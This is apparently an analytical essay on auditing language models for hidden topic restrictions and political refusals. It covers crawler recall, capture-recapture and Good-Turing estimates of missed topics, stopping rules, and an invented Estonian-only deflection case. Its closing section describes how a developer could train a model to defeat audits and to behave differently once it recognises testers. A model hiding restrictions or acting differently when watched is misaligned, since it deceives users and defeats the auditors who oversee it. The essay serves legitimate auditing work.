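Concern for the user's safety could produce much the same pattern as legal caution. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive places. Most models also refused requests for flyers, which people might carry at a protest, more often than requests for limericks. But a model's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's supposed rule about world leaders shows. Also, the Board's user was in Australia, where a flyer against the Thai king is much less dangerous than in Thailand.

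GPT-5.2's results fit ordinary safety tuning best. It refused 23% of requests to criticize the permissive governments and 24% of requests to criticize the restrictive ones, which looks like general caution about political material. For the other models, more than one explanation probably applies, and the Board says it can't determine the causes. The matched requests described earlier separate the effect of the place from the effect of the task better than these surveys, because they change one detail at a time.

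### What these lists could not find

Pan and Xu came across one restriction that their 145 questions didn't cover. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall. A list of sensitive political subjects probably wouldn't include a tourist attraction. They suggest that a nearby rock inscription praising Mao might be the reason for the refusal, but they don't report testing whether it was consistent or came from a filter.

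They wrote their main list of questions in June 2023 and reused it on DeepSeek in 2025, so it can't include anything that became sensitive in between. It also omits the November 2022 protests against China's Covid lockdowns, because its sources mostly cover earlier events.

Each study also tests for one kind of restriction. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, but they all concern subjects that matter to the Chinese government, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o would refuse questions on subjects that OpenAI, an American company, might have its own reasons to avoid. The Board chose rulers and institutions in ten places, so it could not have found a restriction on a company, a local scandal, or a ruler elsewhere.

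Auditors can still use these published results to test a discovery method. Llama 4 Maverick would be a good first case because its weights are public and the Board found several clear refusals that few people would have guessed. An auditor could run the Iterated Prefill Crawler on it without mentioning politics, then check whether the crawler finds its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Rager and colleagues crawled an earlier Llama model and reported none of the political restrictions they found in R1. If a new crawl also missed the refusals about the two kings, the reason might be that the Board asked for protest flyers, which the crawler might never do.

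## Judging how complete the list is

Pan and Xu came across DeepSeek's refusal about the Great Wall by accident, so nobody knows how many similar refusals their questions missed. Similarly, when a systematic search stops finding new topics, it may have found them all or it may be stuck, for instance because a crawler keeps listing terms close to the ones it already has.

### What recall on a known model shows

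The Iterated Prefill Crawler had a recall of 0.83 on Tulu 3. If it found 50 restricted topics in a model with unpublished rules, dividing 50 by 0.83 would give an estimated total of about 60, assuming that model's restrictions are as easy to find as Tulu 3's.

The results for R1 show why this is risky. Plain asking did nearly as well as the crawler on Tulu 3 but missed R1's Chinese political topics. Rager and colleagues conclude that the Tulu 3 comparison does not carry over to R1. They note that even two models built on the same base can differ greatly. Tulu-3-8B and the 8-billion-parameter version of R1 both started as Llama-3.1-8B, but the R1 version learned from the outputs of a much larger model whose training focused on logic, reasoning and code. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that an agent's success at uncovering a model's hidden behaviour depended heavily on how the model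 had learned it.

Tulu 3's 36 topics are also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from the topics developers restrict, the 95% confidence interval for the crawler's recall would be 68% to 92%.

A ground-truth test is better at exposing a method's weaknesses than at measuring how much the method missed in other models. All six topics that the crawler missed concern the kind of request rather than its subject, so the crawler will probably miss similar restrictions in other models. An auditor who has the audited model's weights can run a more relevant test by training ten invented restrictions into a copy and counting how many the search finds. The result would still depend on which restrictions the auditor thought of planting.

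### Comparing two searches

Without a model whose restrictions are already known, an auditor can estimate the number of missing topics by running two searches and comparing their lists. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, they tag and release one group of animals, then catch a second. If many in the second group have tags, the population is probably small. Researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

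If the searches find n₁ and n₂ topics, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one crawl finds 40 restricted topics and a second finds 35, including 28 (70%) of those 40. If the second crawl also found 70% of all restricted topics, the total is 35 / 0.7 = 50. Together the crawls found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different topics, so about three are missing. With numbers this small, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from 47 to about 54.

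The formula assumes that the two samples are random and independent (*One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity Using Respondent-Driven Capture-Recapture*, 2017). Two crawls of the same model are neither random nor independent, because they tend to miss the same topics. Suppose the model has 100 restricted topics, and neither crawl can reach 50 of them. If the first crawl finds 80% of the other 50 and the second finds 70%, they will again list 40 and 35 topics with 28 in common. The estimate is still 50, but the crawls have missed 53 topics instead of three.

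The estimate can be far too low even if both crawls could reach every topic. Suppose each crawl has a 90% chance of finding each of 40 easy topics and a 10% chance of finding each of 60 hard ones. On average, each finds 42 topics, with 33 in common, so the estimate is 53 instead of 100. More generally,

estimate ≈ N × p q / (p q + c)

Here N is the true total, p and q are the two crawls' average chances of finding a topic, and c is the covariance between those chances across topics. If the topics that are easy for one crawl to find are also easy for the other, c is positive and the estimate is too low.

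An auditor can reduce c by using two different methods, such as a crawl and a search through encyclopedia titles. But if one search covers only politics and the other only business, c is negative and the estimate is too high. Failing to match topics that both searches found also raises the estimate. If the auditor counts "Tiananmen" and "4 June" as separate topics and misses three other matches, the overlap falls from 28 to 24 and the estimate rises to 58.

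### Topics that turn up only once

A single search can also give a clue about what it missed. If most topics have turned up many times, there are probably few left to find, but if many have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up at all. The Good-Turing estimate, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the fraction of a sample that appears exactly once, makes this precise:

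chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁ / n

The chance that the next find is a new topic is about f₁/n, where n is the number of finds, including repeats, and f₁ is the number of topics found exactly once. Suppose an auditor asks 20,000 random questions and records 200 refusals on 47 topics, six of which appear once. The chance that the next refusal concerns a new topic is about 6/200, or 3%. The chance that the next question triggers an unlisted restriction is about 6/20,000, or 0.03%.

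Neither figure is the number of missing topics, since one fairly common topic and hundreds of very rare ones could have the same combined probability. Chao's estimator gives a minimum for that number. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use this version, where f₂ is the number of topics found exactly twice:

missing topics ≥ f₁ (f₁ − 1) / (2 (f₂ + 1))

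If four topics appear twice, the minimum is 6 × 5 / (2 × 5) = 3, which again suggests a total of at least 50. Spangher and colleagues apply the formula to fragments of prompts that improve a model's performance, which they collect from the web, a language model and an automatic prompt optimiser. They caution that the estimate covers only what these sources could eventually produce. So this estimate, too, leaves out any topic that a search can't reach.

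Dividing topics more finely also changes the estimate of completeness. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) estimate how much of a system's real-world use falls into situations with too little data. When they split 14 physical activities into 78 categories using the same data, the estimated share rose. Similarly, a list of individual dissidents will look less complete than one with a single entry for all dissidents.

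Using these formulas on a crawl would require two changes. The auditor would have to record how often each topic came up, because the Iterated Prefill Crawler discards duplicates. The auditor would also have to make each find less dependent on earlier ones, because the Good-Turing estimate assumes independent draws. Starting many short crawls from unrelated seeds and counting each topic once per crawl would help with this second change.

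### Has anyone tried this on restricted topics?

No published study appears to have used these estimators to judge how complete a list of restricted topics is. They are well established in software testing, where *STADS* (2018) treats the search for bugs as a search for new species. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Good-Turing can estimate the chance that an attacker will find a flaw that the tester missed, provided the attacker's tools and resources are no better than the tester's. The same condition would apply to an audit, so a low estimate wouldn't rule out restrictions that a better method could find.

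Researchers have also used such estimators to evaluate language models. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) scores generated text with capture-recapture. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of Good-Turing to estimate how much of a model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its output, and divides the number of items seen by the estimated total. For the list of 47 topics, that ratio would be 47/50, or 94%. This would estimate recall only for topics the search could reach.

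### When to stop

One stopping rule comes from research on software vulnerabilities. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) treats a set of categories as complete when f₁/n is below 5% and Chao's estimate of the number of missing categories is below one. The invented audit meets the first condition, at 3%, but not the second, because the estimate is at least three missing topics. The auditor should therefore continue.

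An auditor who recalculates after every question and stops at the first good result will sometimes stop too early by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an imaginary bet. In a simple version for restricted topics, the auditor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the chance of finding a new topic is below 5%. Each question that finds nothing new multiplies the money by 1.05, and each one that finds a new topic multiplies it by 0.05.

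If the chance is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. The money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often the auditor checks. If it reaches 20, the auditor can stop with 95% confidence. Reaching 20 takes 62 questions in a row without a new topic. Because a single new topic loses 95% of the money, the full method averages over bets of different sizes and starting times.

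Li, Hays and colleagues tested their method on real coding-agent sessions with 538 kinds of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of finding a new kind was below 10%. When an automatic judge did most of the labelling, the method needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions. An auditor who relies on a judge to detect refusals could likewise use fewer verified labels in exchange for more sessions.

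The guarantee holds for questions drawn at random from a fixed pool, even if the auditor favours some questions by a known amount. Nobody knows that amount for a crawler, because the model itself produces the terms. The estimate also gives all failures equal weight, so an auditor could stop with a 1% chance of finding a new topic even if that topic were a massacre.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* uses a simpler rule, stopping when the leading candidate is clearly ahead of the second. This cut the queries on the TOFU dataset from 5,000 to 2,488 and still found the target every time. But the rule works only for a single hidden target, because if there are two, the second candidate may also be a real target and stay close to the first.

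### What 60 clean answers rule out

Suppose an auditor asks 60 independent questions and gets no refusals. If the true refusal rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 4.9%, so a refusal rate of up to about 5% is still plausible. A quick approximation is the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

Sixty questions without a refusal are strong evidence that the model does not restrict a topic if all 60 concern that topic. Even five are enough to rule out a refusal rate of one half or more, because a model that refuses half the time would answer all five only 3% of the time. The evidence is much weaker if the 60 questions concern topics drawn at random from a list of 100,000, because a 5% upper limit on the refusal rate still allows 5,000 restricted topics. Lowering that limit to ten topics would take about 30,000 tests without a refusal.

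Missed refusals weaken the result further. If a phrase list detects only 56% of refusals, the limit for 60 clean answers rises from 5% to about 9%. If the model deflects and the test never detects deflections, 60 clean answers set no limit. Sixty paraphrases of one question also don't count as 60 independent tests.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the method is more sensitive. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a procedure that finds a problem 90% of the time if one exists and raises a false alarm 10% of the time if none does. One clean result from it cuts the odds of a problem to a ninth of what they were. By comparison, 520 clean prompts barely help distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. This reasoning is hard to apply to a topic audit because nobody knows whether a crawler's chance of finding an unknown restriction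 is 90% or zero.

### An obscure company in one language

Suppose a developer trains a model to deflect questions about Kaldvere Freight, an obscure invented company, but only in Estonian. The model names the company's owner when asked in English, so it has the information, but it responds to the same question in Estonian with general remarks about the freight industry.

Self-report would almost certainly miss this restriction. The model may not be able to describe what it learned from examples of deflection, and it would have to name the company unprompted.

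Crawling would probably also fail, because no other restricted topic leads to Kaldvere Freight. Even if the model named the company by chance, the Iterated Prefill Crawler would probably discard the name. Its refusal test is set up for English and Chinese, and the model answers English questions about the company normally. The test also looks for refusals, but the model deflects instead of refusing.

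**Activation scanning** with the fear lexicon would miss the company because the lexicon contains only single words and measures open refusal, not deflection. Adding the company's name might not help. Zhang and colleagues could predict a word's score fairly well (a correlation of 0.78) from its input embedding, the vector that represents the word before the model processes any context. The score therefore seems to depend largely on a word's general meaning, so this name would probably score like any other freight company's. A scan of whole Estonian questions, using a direction fitted to deflections, would be more likely to find the company.

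Model comparison would show the difference, but only once someone asked two models about Kaldvere Freight in Estonian. A crosscoder could find it without that question, but only if it had a feature for the company, and the text used to train it might never mention the company.

Adaptive search has the best chance, because the auditor could take candidates from a business register without suspecting any of them. Targeted Active Search would need a test that detects deflections. It would also have to test nearly every name, because the model discusses all the related companies and testing them wouldn't reveal much.

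That is still feasible. If the register has 200,000 companies, asking about each in Estonian and English takes 400,000 queries. A judge can then flag companies for which the English answer contains facts that the Estonian answer lacks. Without the English answers, the model's vague replies about small companies would look like deflections, because it will know little about most of them. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the companies, 4,000 need a second test, and if its errors are independent, about 80 need a third.

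Some of the remaining differences will reflect the model's weaker Estonian. The auditor can check this by asking the model to translate its English answer into Estonian. If it translates the owner's name and role correctly but won't give them when asked in Estonian, poor Estonian isn't the cause.

Testing only a sample of the register would save queries but would probably miss the company. If the model deflected on none of 1,000 randomly chosen companies, the full register could still contain up to 600 restricted ones, by the rule of three.

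### Three harder versions

Suppose every developer restricts Kaldvere Freight, perhaps because the company has threatened them all with lawsuits. Comparing one developer's model with another's would not reveal the restriction, and a crosscoder would treat any feature for the company as shared. Comparing each model's Estonian and English answers would still work. The judge might share the restriction, though, so a person who reads Estonian should check a sample of the replies, including some that the judge accepted.

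In the second version, the model describes the company fluently in Estonian but leaves out a chemical spill. A crawler or an adaptive search that looks for refusals or deflections would miss the omission, even if it asked about the company. If the English answer mentions the spill, comparing the individual claims in the two answers would reveal it. If the model omits the spill in both languages, the auditor needs another source, such as a newspaper archive or another model's answer. Asking the model to check its reply for falsehoods may not help, because every sentence in it could be true.

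In the third version, the developer has trained the model to pass known audits. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a method allows developers to do this, though they think public awareness is worth the risk. Self-report and crawling are the easiest to defeat, because the developer can train the model to complete a prefilled list with harmless topics. Two crawls would then miss the same topics, and a capture-recapture estimate could make the list look complete when it isn't.

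The developer would find it harder to hide the restriction from ordinary questions, because the model has to deflect them for the restriction to affect users. The developer could try making the model vague about every freight company, but *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* argues that this makes a model less useful and may still leave a detectable boundary. Varying the wording of the deflections probably wouldn't be enough either, because a search can combine evidence from many replies.

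The developer's best defence may be to recognise the auditor. Hundreds of thousands of similar questions about companies don't look like normal use, so a service could answer them truthfully while still deflecting ordinary users. Kaur points out that if a model detects a test and follows a single policy throughout, more questions add little information. The auditor would do better to collect real Estonian conversations from users who agree to share them, although very few are likely to mention Kaldvere Freight.
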